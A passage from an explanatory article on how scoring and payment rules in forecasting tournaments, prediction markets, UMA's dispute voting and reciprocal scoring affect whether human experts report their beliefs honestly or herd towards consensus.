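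Ten yes-or-no questions were not enough to favor honest forecasters, however. Sempere and Lawsen simulated skilled forecasters who moved their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. These forecasters reached the top five most often. Honest forecasters of equal skill did so less often than unskilled forecasters, whose larger errors gave them a better chance of a high score by luck.

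Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025) that even a very long competition does not guarantee honesty. A clear favourite may want to move her reports towards everyone else's. Suppose the probability on each question is either 90% or 10%, and she knows which, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she is honest, she wins as long as fewer than 30% of the questions go against her. If she says 70% and 30% instead, she wins as long as fewer than 40% do. This lowers her expected score but makes her more likely to win.

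In this example with 25 questions, hedging only cuts her chance of losing from about 0.2% to less than 0.01%, so a slight preference for honesty would outweigh that gain. Her hedged reports would still mislead anyone who wanted the probabilities rather than the name of the winner.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two competitors will be roughly honest if each thinks the contest is close and is sufficiently unsure what the other will report. A small improvement in a competitor's expected score then raises her chance of winning roughly in proportion, so she does best to aim for a good score. These conditions may hold in many geopolitical tournaments, but they can fail in a very long contest because the better forecaster's lead becomes obvious.

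### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can always make honest reporting strictly better than every other report. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but for any set of outcomes she either wins or loses, so different reports will sometimes give her the same chance of winning.

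Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. Each forecaster's score is 1 minus her Brier loss. With n forecasters, her chance of winning is

(1 + her score − the average score of the others) / n

They adapted this from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004). *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* proposed paying each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average of the others' scores. She can't affect the others' scores, so subtracting their average doesn't change her incentive to be honest. In the example with a rival at 70%, the lottery changes her best report from an exaggeration to the truth.

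| Her report (she believes 60%) | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50.5% |
| 71% | 60% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 60% | 42.5% |

The lottery works whatever a forecaster's rivals report and however much she dislikes risk, because there is only one prize and she always wants a better chance of it. But it is poor at finding the best forecaster, because with n entrants nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time.

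A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But this version guarantees honesty only if each forecaster treats the questions as unrelated, so that learning about one would not change her beliefs about another.

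I-ELF may need a great many questions. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of entrants, compared with log n for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. The researchers' formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 questions in the ordinary contest and about 440,000 under I-ELF. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer questions may often be enough, but most tournaments have far fewer than 1,500.

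Frongillo and colleagues therefore proposed accepting approximate honesty. Their scheme also chooses the winner at random, but the odds depend on total scores and change only slightly with any one report. A forecaster always does worse if she strays more than a small, known distance from her belief. Allowing these small departures means that the number of questions needed grows only with log n.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) covers a different setting, where an organiser must choose one expert to rely on for each new question. Before each choice, its scheme holds a new lottery for every past question. Less accurate forecasts are more likely to earn penalty points, and the organiser relies on the expert with the fewest. Experts do best by reporting exactly what they believe, even if they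 plan many questions ahead, provided that they treat the questions as unrelated.

The drawback is that the organiser will sometimes rely on the wrong expert. The organiser's total shortfall compared with the best expert grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of experts. With 100 times as many questions, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per question falls to a little over a tenth of its previous value. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that the shortfall must grow with the number of experts in this way under any exactly honest scheme, but they have not proved it.

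Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has ever used ELF or the approximately honest alternative. They think one important reason is that the winner depends on chance. Even with a lottery, forecasters may still have an incentive to exaggerate if the organiser publishes the scores, because a forecaster may value a high rank more than the prize money, as Sempere and Lawsen point out.

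### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a contest without a lottery. They argue that outcomes are too noisy a standard. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score despite having been almost exactly right. Their scheme, WOMAC, scores each forecaster by how close her forecast is to an average of the forecasts of the most accurate other forecasters. It selects those forecasters for each question by their accuracy on the other questions.

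WOMAC was tested on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on a US government-funded tournament. In both, WOMAC scores predicted people's accuracy on new questions better than ordinary scores did. But the entrants were not competing for WOMAC scores, so the results don't show whether WOMAC would have kept them honest.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser can score everyone against the true probability. Their scheme, WOMAC, only estimates that probability from other people's reports, and they have not proved the same result for it. They argue that forecasters won't try to predict one another because WOMAC compares them only with people whose accuracy it has checked.

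That argument is weak when a forecaster knows something the best of her peers do not. Suppose the panel member believes a bank has a 30% chance of failing, but expects even her most accurate colleagues to say 10% because they have not heard what she has. Her best report under WOMAC is then 10%. The theory covers a case in which forecasters have no informative public evidence. Without such evidence, she would have no reason to expect her colleagues to cluster around a particular figure, and her own belief would be her best guess at theirs. But the members of a ministry's panel do have such evidence, because they have all read the bank's accounts.

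### Rules on forecasting platforms

A platform can also undermine a proper score in how it combines scores. Good Judgment Open lets people update their forecasts and averages their Brier scores over the life of a question. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this average was not proper, because the site mishandled questions that ended early.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it happens it will do so within two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks determine her whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. Her expected loss is

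0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when p is about 74%. She should report 74% although she believes 10%. The remedy is to give each day the same weight however early the question ends. Both terms then include the factor 2/52, and 10% becomes her best report.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and had raised it during an earlier government-funded tournament, but that other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that its "superforecasters", whom it selects partly from the top 2% of users on the public site, used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

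Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in 2021 that critics of Metaculus agreed its points system was proper but objected that people could earn points on many questions even when they were completely wrong. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour researching one. The site's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the system was meant to encourage many predictions and that accurate ones still earned far more.

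Someone who wanted points without effort did best by copying the community's forecast. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a user could reach the top 100 within a few months this way. Copying is not dishonest if the user has no better information, and it does not move the community forecast. But it makes the forecast slower to respond to news, and makes it look as though many people have independently reached the same figure.

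Metaculus has since introduced a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question and averages zero. This removes the points for taking part, but copying can still raise a forecaster's score, because the average of differing forecasts scores better than the forecasters do on average. Suppose half the users say 20% and half say 60%. Under the Brier score, their average loss is 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. Someone who copies their average of 40% has a loss of 0.36 or 0.16, which is 0.04 better either way. The same reasoning holds for Metaculus's logarithmic score, and the site's *Scores FAQ* has an entry on why the community forecast gets a positive Peer score.

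Metaculus also hides the community forecast when a question first opens, so early forecasters cannot copy it. It extended this period for many questions in its Quarterly Cup tournament to help identify exceptional forecasters. But hiding the forecast only delays copying, since users can update their own forecasts once it appears.

Comparing forecasters with one another gives them a reason to keep evidence to themselves. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because they had realised it was better for them not to share. Such a forecaster may report her belief honestly without telling others the reasons for it.

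### How markets pay for disagreement

Traders in prediction markets can't expect to profit by copying the market price. They buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is 10 cents and the panel member believes the event has a 30% chance, she expects to make 20 cents on each share she buys. If she agreed with the price, she would expect to make nothing. As Astral Codex Ten points out, someone who guessed at random on a thousand markets would lose a lot of money.

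The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that pays traders exactly according to a proper scoring rule. Each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and receives the improvement in its score, or pays the difference if the score gets worse. Under the Brier score, the panel member expects to gain 0.04 by replacing the current 10% with her own 30%, and nothing by leaving it at 10%. But under an ordinary Brier score, someone who copies a good consensus earns almost as much as someone who improves on it.

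She should still ask why the price is 10%, since the other traders may know something she doesn't. If she has little money or dislikes risk, she may also stop buying before the price reaches 30%. Questions about the distant future are especially unattractive to traders. Astral Codex Ten notes that someone who wins an even bet after 100 years has only doubled her money, and would probably have made far more in the stock market.

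A trader who has bought shares has a reason to publish her evidence, because she can sell at a profit if other traders come to agree with her. She would profit just as much if they believed false evidence. In 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. Sempere and Lawsen cite a report that shares in Stabenow's re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, before recovering to 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the group mainly wanted to fool the press, but anyone who knew the poll was fake could have made money from it.

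## What happens when experts are paid to agree?

John Maynard Keynes thought that professional investors often bet on one another's opinions. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A reader who wanted to win would therefore pick the faces she expected others to pick, rather than the ones she found prettiest. The others would be doing the same, so she had to guess what they would guess about one another.

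The competitors in Keynes's beauty contest all see the same photographs, but experts usually have some evidence that their colleagues lack. Paying experts to agree can lead them to leave that evidence out of their reports.

### How private evidence disappears

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a game in which players want to be close both to the truth and to one another. Applied to a panel of experts, each expert's loss is

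(1 − r) × (her report − the truth)² + r × (her report − the average report)²

where r is the weight on agreement. (In the original game, players compete to be closest to the others, so one player's gain is another's loss. This doesn't change anyone's best report.) She minimises her expected loss by reporting

(1 − r) × her estimate of the truth + r × her estimate of the average report

Suppose a forecaster sees a public signal of 10 and a private signal of 30. The two are equally precise, so her best estimate of the truth is 20. She therefore expects her colleagues' private signals, which have independent errors, to average 20 too.

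She still has to work out what her colleagues will do with their signals. Suppose everyone puts a weight of k on the private signal and the rest on the public one. She then expects an average report of 10 + 10k, so her best report is

(1 − r) × 20 + r × (10 + 10k)

In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so her report must also equal 10 + 20k. Solving for k gives (1 − r)/(2 − r). More generally, if the public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, the weight on the private signal is

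β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

Satopaa's model of forecasters who dislike standing apart has the same formula. The table shows what the formula implies in this example. The last column assumes a very large panel and signals whose errors have a variance of 1.

| Weight on agreement (r) | Weight on private signal | Her report | Squared error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 0.25 |
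| 0.5 | 33% | 16.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 13.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 11.0 | 0.91 |

As r approaches 1, her report approaches 10. Her own estimate is 20, but she expects each colleague to average the public signal of 10 with a private signal of about 20. She therefore expects the average colleague's estimate to be 15. By the same reasoning, she expects the average colleague to expect the others' estimates to average 12.5. Each further step halves the distance to 10, because the public signal is the only evidence that everyone knows everyone has. The more she earns by agreeing, the more these later steps affect her report.

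Every expert interprets her evidence correctly and gives the best answer to the question she is paid to answer, so this herding requires neither timidity nor deceit. An organiser who knew r and the precision of both signals could work back from an expert's report of 13.3 to her private signal of 30. In practice organisers seldom know these figures, and rounding can remove any trace of the private signal. With r at 0.99 she would report 10.2, which becomes 10, the public signal, if the panel works in whole numbers.

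If r is exactly 1, any number can be an equilibrium as long as everyone expects it, as with the panel paid for closeness to its own average. Morris and Shin proved that there is only one equilibrium if r is below 1. A small payment for accuracy therefore stops the panel from settling on an arbitrary number, but its members still put most of the weight on the public signal.

An organiser who averages the reports would want experts to rely mostly on their private signals, because an error in the public signal affects every report. With ten experts and equally precise signals, the average would be most accurate if each expert put 91% of the weight on her private signal. Honest experts put 50% on it, and experts with an r of 0.8 put 17%.

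Paying experts to agree also weakens their incentive to look for evidence. Morris and Shin point out that someone who will give private information little weight has less reason to spend time or money getting it.

Paying experts to agree can even make a newly published figure harmful. Suppose r is 0.8 and the experts have only their private signals, whose errors have a variance of 1. The ministry then publishes a figure one tenth as precise as a private signal. If the experts were honest, their average squared error would fall from 1 to 0.91. Instead it rises to 1.56, because they give the figure too much weight. The figure would have to be more than 60% as precise as a private signal to reduce the error.

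The economist Lars Svensson replied, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model favours transparency except in very special circumstances. The formulas largely support him. A small improvement in an existing public figure can do harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the figure, and official statistics are rarely that imprecise by comparison. This is a reason to publish good figures, but experts still give their private evidence too little weight whenever r is above zero.

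In laboratory versions of the game, players rely on the public signal less than the theory predicts, apparently because they think only a few steps ahead. But even one or two steps can move a report well below the expert's belief. In the example with r at 0.8, an expert who believes the answer is 20 should report 16 if she assumes that her colleagues will report their beliefs, and 14.4 if she assumes that they have all made the same calculation.

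### Paying two people for the same answer

The simplest way to pay for agreement is to ask two people the same question separately and reward them if their answers match. Computer scientists call this output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players saw the same picture, typed words to describe it, and scored when both had typed the same word. The game produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

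In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) asked what such a scheme can reliably reveal. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know the species, or may know it but type "bird" because he doubts that she does. "Woodcock" is a safe answer only if the species is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

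Waggoner and Chen proved that, for any question and whatever the players know, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer based on their common knowledge. Each would earn strictly less by changing only her own answer. However, their answers need not reflect evidence that only one of them has.

Paying experts to agree can sometimes bring out more of their evidence. Suppose Anna and Beth have the same kind of signals as in the cascade example, each right 70% of the time. Their signals will match 58% of the time, so if Beth reports hers honestly, Anna does best to do the same. But the organiser would have to know that the evidence was of this kind, and both always saying "fail" would still be an equilibrium.

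In other cases, both experts may give an answer they know is wrong. The probabilities in this story come from an example in Waggoner and Chen. There is a 40% chance that a bank will fail, a 35% chance that a private buyer will save it, and a 25% chance that the government will. Anna knows whether the bank will survive, but not who would save it. Beth knows only whether the government will step in. They earn a dollar if they both say "fail" or both say "survive".

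Suppose the government is going to save the bank, so both women are certain that it will survive. Anna doesn't know who the rescuer is, and thinks there is a 58% chance that it is a private buyer. In that case Beth would know only that the government was staying out. She would put the chance of failure at 53% and, if honest, say "fail". Anna therefore says "fail" to match her. Anna would also say "fail" if the bank were going to fail, so she says it in every case. Once Beth works this out, she always says "fail" too. The bank had a 60% chance of survival at the start, so they would have been right more often if they had ignored their private information and said "survive".

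Waggoner and Chen showed that when two people each report a number and are penalized by the squared distance between their answers, this kind of reasoning leads them to the average implied by their common knowledge. There is no such guarantee when they are asked for the most likely answer or the median.

Waggoner and Chen proved that when there is no known answer to check reports against, no payment scheme can guarantee a strict equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge, unless its designer assumes something about what the participants know. They also showed that practically every such scheme has an uninformative equilibrium. The Bayesian truth serum, which corrects for how common people expect an answer to be, relies on assumptions about what participants know.

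Output agreement still has practical advantages. It is easy to explain, and it can pay people immediately for forecasts whose outcomes are years away. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, has a similar advantage.

### When the consensus is part of the question

Share prices depend partly on what investors think of them, so a person forecasting them has a reason to consider other people's opinions even if nobody pays her to agree. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, looked for signs that forecasters do this in a monthly survey by the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim. The survey asks about 350 professionals, mostly at German banks, institutional investors and large companies, whether various stock markets will rise, fall or stay the same over the next six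 months. The centre publishes the average but keeps individual answers private.

Rangvid and colleagues analyzed answers that 453 forecasters gave between December 1991 and October 2008. They used the previous month's published average to approximate the consensus each forecaster expected. This was reasonable because the average changed slowly, and using a statistical prediction of the new average instead gave nearly the same results.

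Forecasters tended to be more optimistic when the previous average was higher. They were 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise in American shares when that average was one standard deviation above its mean than when it was one standard deviation below. Overall, they predicted a rise 39% of the time. For German shares, the difference was 6 points and the overall figure was 62%. These estimates allowed for each forecaster's own previous answer, recent share returns, interest rates and other economic conditions.

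Rangvid and colleagues argue that this was not reputational herding, because no outsider could tell who had made which forecast. They think the forecasters behaved as Keynes described, taking account of the consensus because they expected it to move prices. If so, a forecaster who said "up" because others were optimistic was reporting her private belief about the market.

Two comparisons offer some support. The link with the consensus was stronger among portfolio managers, whose pay often depends on whether they beat the market, and weaker among company treasurers and finance directors. In the American forecasts, the differences were about 10% and 20% respectively. The link was also stronger among younger forecasters, whom other studies had found more inclined to follow market trends.

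But both comparisons have other possible explanations. Younger forecasters may follow the average because they trust their own judgment less, which would be informational herding. Rangvid and colleagues report that a high average did not predict high returns, so forecasters apparently had little to learn from it, but they may not have known that. Portfolio managers may have brought habits from their published work to an anonymous survey.

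The consensus may not have influenced the forecasters at all. If good news in March made everyone optimistic and still affected their opinions in April, April's forecasts would resemble March's average even if nobody had looked at it. Rangvid and colleagues also found that forecasters who had been more optimistic than the average tended to become less so, but ordinary noise would produce the same pattern, as Clements showed for economists. The main result was strong up to 2001, while the average was mostly rising, but absent from 2002 to 2008, while the average was falling. The survey shows that anonymous forecasts can move with the consensus, but it is weak evidence of why they do.

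### Settling bets by majority vote

The prediction market Polymarket leaves disputed bets to UMA, a system that pays people to agree, with large sums at stake. Holders of a digital token vote on how the bet turned out. To vote, they must first lock up, or stake, some of their tokens, and votes count in proportion to the tokens staked.

According to UMA's *FAQs*, a person who proposes an answer puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else puts down a deposit to dispute it. If the dispute goes to a vote, voters have 24 hours to submit encrypted answers and another 24 hours to reveal them. An answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens to win, or the question goes to another round.

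In UMA's voting system, anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of her stake, and the winners divide the proceeds. The payments are made without checking the winning answer against the facts, though UMA describes the losers as "incorrect". OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the system, described the penalty as a transfer from minority voters and absentees to majority voters.

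Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and the winning side always has 80% of the total stake. Under the formulas in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, she loses 10 tokens if she is on the losing side and gains 2.5 if she is on the winning side. She thinks the right answer is probably "yes" but is 90% sure that "no" will win. She can expect to lose 8.75 tokens by voting "yes" and to gain 1.25 by voting "no". Neither figure depends on how sure she is that "yes" is right.

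These are small sums. Voters also earn roughly 17% a year on their staked tokens however they vote, so an occasional dissenter can easily afford the penalty. UMA set the penalty so that someone who got every vote wrong, or missed them all, would lose about as much as she earned from staking.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret the votes. Polymarket had taken bets on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. That day, Polymarket said in a note added to the market that confirmation after the deadline did not count, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). When the question reached UMA's voters, 98.6% of the voting power backed "no".

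Traders who had bet on "yes" were furious, since the company had sold bitcoin before the deadline. One, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that UMA's voters had to ratify the result even if they found it ridiculous, because Polymarket had written it into the rules. Some voters may sincerely have thought the note settled the matter. Others may have thought it changed the bet unfairly, but knew that everyone else had read it too. Both groups had a reason to vote "no", so the near-unanimous result doesn't show how large either was.

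Critics had made the same complaint in 2025, after a dispute over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. PolymarketGuide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side* sets out their argument that the penalty gives people a reason to vote for the consensus they expect rather than the answer they believe.

Voters may also have money on the bets they are judging. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake. In most disputed markets, more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets. The gain from a large bet could easily outweigh a 0.1% penalty. When a few wallets hold most of the votes, smaller voters have good reason to guess how the owners of those wallets will vote.

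UMA acknowledges that voters have an incentive to side with the majority, but argues that informed voters who cannot see one another's votes will choose the true answer. The argument follows the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who have to coordinate without talking often do so by choosing whatever seems most obvious, such as a famous landmark in a strange city. UMA adds that a corrupt result would destroy confidence in the token, so voters would lose far more on their holdings than they could gain by cheating.

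The second argument applies most strongly to the largest holders. Someone with a tiny share of the votes can hardly affect the result, so concern for the token's value gives her little reason to pay the penalty for dissenting. Secret voting also leaves an incentive to guess the majority, especially because UMA's voters discuss disputes in a public forum before they vote. UMA does not penalise dissent in votes on how to run the system, so that people can "vote their personal opinions" without losing money.

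The first argument is sound when everyone can check the answer. If the question is who won the Super Bowl, the result is common knowledge, and Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies that voting for the true winner is an equilibrium. But a finance ministry consults experts because some may know things that others don't. If it paid them to agree, the panel member who had talked to the former auditor would have no reason to let what she heard affect her report.

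## Can experts be scored on predicting one another?

Some questions that a ministry puts to experts have answers that no one will ever be able to check. If it asks how many banks would fail with a rescue fund and how many without one, it will see only one of the two results. A proper scoring rule needs a known outcome, and paying experts to agree gives them little reason to use evidence their colleagues lack. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that paying forecasters to predict one another can still bring out honest answers if the organiser chooses the forecasters well.

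The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact. Everyone answers the same question. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median, so she does best to report the median she expects.

Suppose a forecaster is scored on predicting another team's median, a task that resembles Keynes's newspaper competition, and she knows that the team's members are accurate and are trying to find the truth. She would expect their median to be too low only if she thought she knew something they didn't. Otherwise, her best estimate of the truth is also her best prediction of their median, so she can report it.

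Karger and colleagues were thinking particularly of policy questions. Suppose an organiser asks how many people will die in a pandemic if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so even a forecaster who is certain that masks save lives might predict more deaths with a mandate. The difference between the two forecasts therefore doesn't measure the effect of the masks. To learn that, the organiser should ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. If the government does nothing, nobody will ever observe the answer, but another team can still forecast it.

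### What forecasters must believe about one another

Forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes no work. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring*, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if two forecasters know that the third always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

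One conscientious forecaster is enough in this example because the prize requires everyone to match. In the actual scheme the target is a team's median, and one person can't move the median of a team of twelve if the other eleven say zero. So the organiser needs most of the forecasters to be conscientious, and all of them to know that most are. The example also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer, which rules out experts who sincerely disagree.

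Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster receives an independent signal of the true figure, θ, and the signal is more precise if she puts in more effort, e. If she reports f and the average report is f̄, her total loss is

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e)

where α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the reward for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. As in Morris and Shin's game, her best report lies between her estimate of the truth and her estimate of the average report. In this model both estimates equal her own signal, so she reports it however large π is. A larger π also makes her work harder, because a more precise signal brings her closer to the truth and to the others.

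The two estimates are equal only because the model contains no public evidence. When forecasters have evidence in common, as they nearly always do, a larger π pulls their reports towards the public estimate.

*Reciprocal Scoring* discusses private evidence, such as a relevant article in a language that few people know. A forecaster who had read the article would do best to ignore it if she thought the other team hadn't seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

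Almost all of that reassurance depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the article is somewhere people might look, in which case each person has a 20% chance of finding it. Otherwise, nobody will find it. Each person still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that the whole team misses the article is now just over 50%.

The difference matters to a panel member who believes that a bank has a 30% chance of failing. Suppose the other team will say 30% if it learns what she knows and 10% if it doesn't. If there is a 0.5% chance that the other team misses her evidence, her best report is 29.9%. If the chance is 50%, her best report is 20%. If her evidence is a private conversation with a former auditor, the other team will almost certainly never hear of it, and her best report is about 10%. Even if someone on the other team finds the evidence,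 he has to tell his teammates and convince enough of them to move the median.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) compares the neglect of secret knowledge to a ban on insider trading, "which is supposed to be good". The comparison suits a market, where a ban protects the other traders, better than a ministry, which may be consulting experts precisely to learn what insiders know. The commentary also points out that good forecasters who expect poor answers from the others will have to give poor answers too. Members therefore need to know that the others are good forecasters, and that the others recognize them as good forecasters too.

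In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere objects that the scheme resembles Keynes's beauty contest. It does, but this does little harm on questions where a good forecaster has no reason to expect mainstream opinion to be wrong.

Forecasters might also be lazy, or two friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and requiring everyone to contribute visibly to their team's discussions. They would also have outside judges award prizes for the best written explanations.

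### Testing the scheme on questions with answers

To test whether the scheme makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues first tried it on questions whose answers they would soon know. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and kept the 1,284 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. Participants predicted ten figures for June 30, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each, they gave a median estimate, which they thought the result was equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and their 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

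Karger and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first, $100 prizes would go to the five people with the best Brier scores. In the second, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. Members of the third, a control group, learned that five of them would win $100 in a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

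The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower is better. The medians are all below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised the control group's average.

| Group | People | Error of median estimate | Error over all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
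| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On median estimates, the Brier and reciprocal groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the control group. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey. The comparison with the control group is less certain when based on each group's average error instead of its median error. The reciprocal group's lead over the control group is then 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07.

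The Brier group did better than the reciprocal group on all five percentiles taken together (p = 0.03), but this doesn't establish that people describe their uncertainty better when they are scored on outcomes. The measure adds up the squared distances between each of the five percentiles and the true figure, which penalises a forecaster for giving an honest range. If her uncertainty is normally distributed, her total will be more than twice as large on average if she gives honest percentiles than if she gives nearly the same figure five times. The Brier group tended to give narrower ranges, which may explain some or all of its advantage. For new COVID-19 cases in New York, its typical 5th and 95th percentiles were 122 and 348, compared with 122 and 413 in the reciprocal group.

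With five prizes for more than 400 people, members of the Brier group were in a contest, which gave them some reason to exaggerate. The control group had different instructions as well as different rewards. Its members were asked to answer as they would if they were chatting with friends, so part of the improvement in the other two groups may have come from being asked to take the task seriously.

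Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes a more basic limitation. The participants were predicting a separate panel of experts, the superforecasters, rather than a group like themselves. Lehmann considers this closer to proxy scoring, in which a forecaster's score depends on how far her forecast is from a combined forecast that stands in for the truth. The participants had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did. Their instructions also said that superforecasters were very accurate and that the best way to win was to be accurate too.

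The experiment therefore shows that members of the public will try about as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality. Lehmann reports a similar result from Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who found that proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did. The experiment doesn't show what an expert would do if she thought the panel was wrong, because very few people recruited online would have had private evidence about the price of oil. Lehmann suggests that skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding.

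### Testing it on questions without answers

For their second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. In the summer of 2020 the teams forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies or sets of policies. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two-week forecasting period, and after that they could use their team's message board and see the team's median forecast. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her forecasts were to the other team's median.

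The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 lives saved in 2020, from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and almost no benefit that year from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine.

Karger and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the scheme produces stable estimates. But they paid the forecasters to agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Both teams also had access to the same epidemiological models and news reports. And some of the ranking was almost inevitable, since a combination of three useful policies should save more lives than any one of them.

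The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. Across both teams, the median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The typical forecaster had put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 at only 5%. These errors show that two separate teams of excellent forecasters can both be wrong at the same time, but not whether the estimated effects of the policies were wrong.

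Later research on the policies partly supported the forecasters. It found, as they had predicted, that banning large gatherings had little effect, but it generally found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten thought the ranking looked broadly reasonable compared with one from a leading scientific paper, but wasn't very impressed, since forecasters could have found that paper and copied it.

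After the tournament, 19 of the 21 remaining participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the difference at about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four people said they had thought the other team might be biased, and three said they might have had information that the other team lacked.

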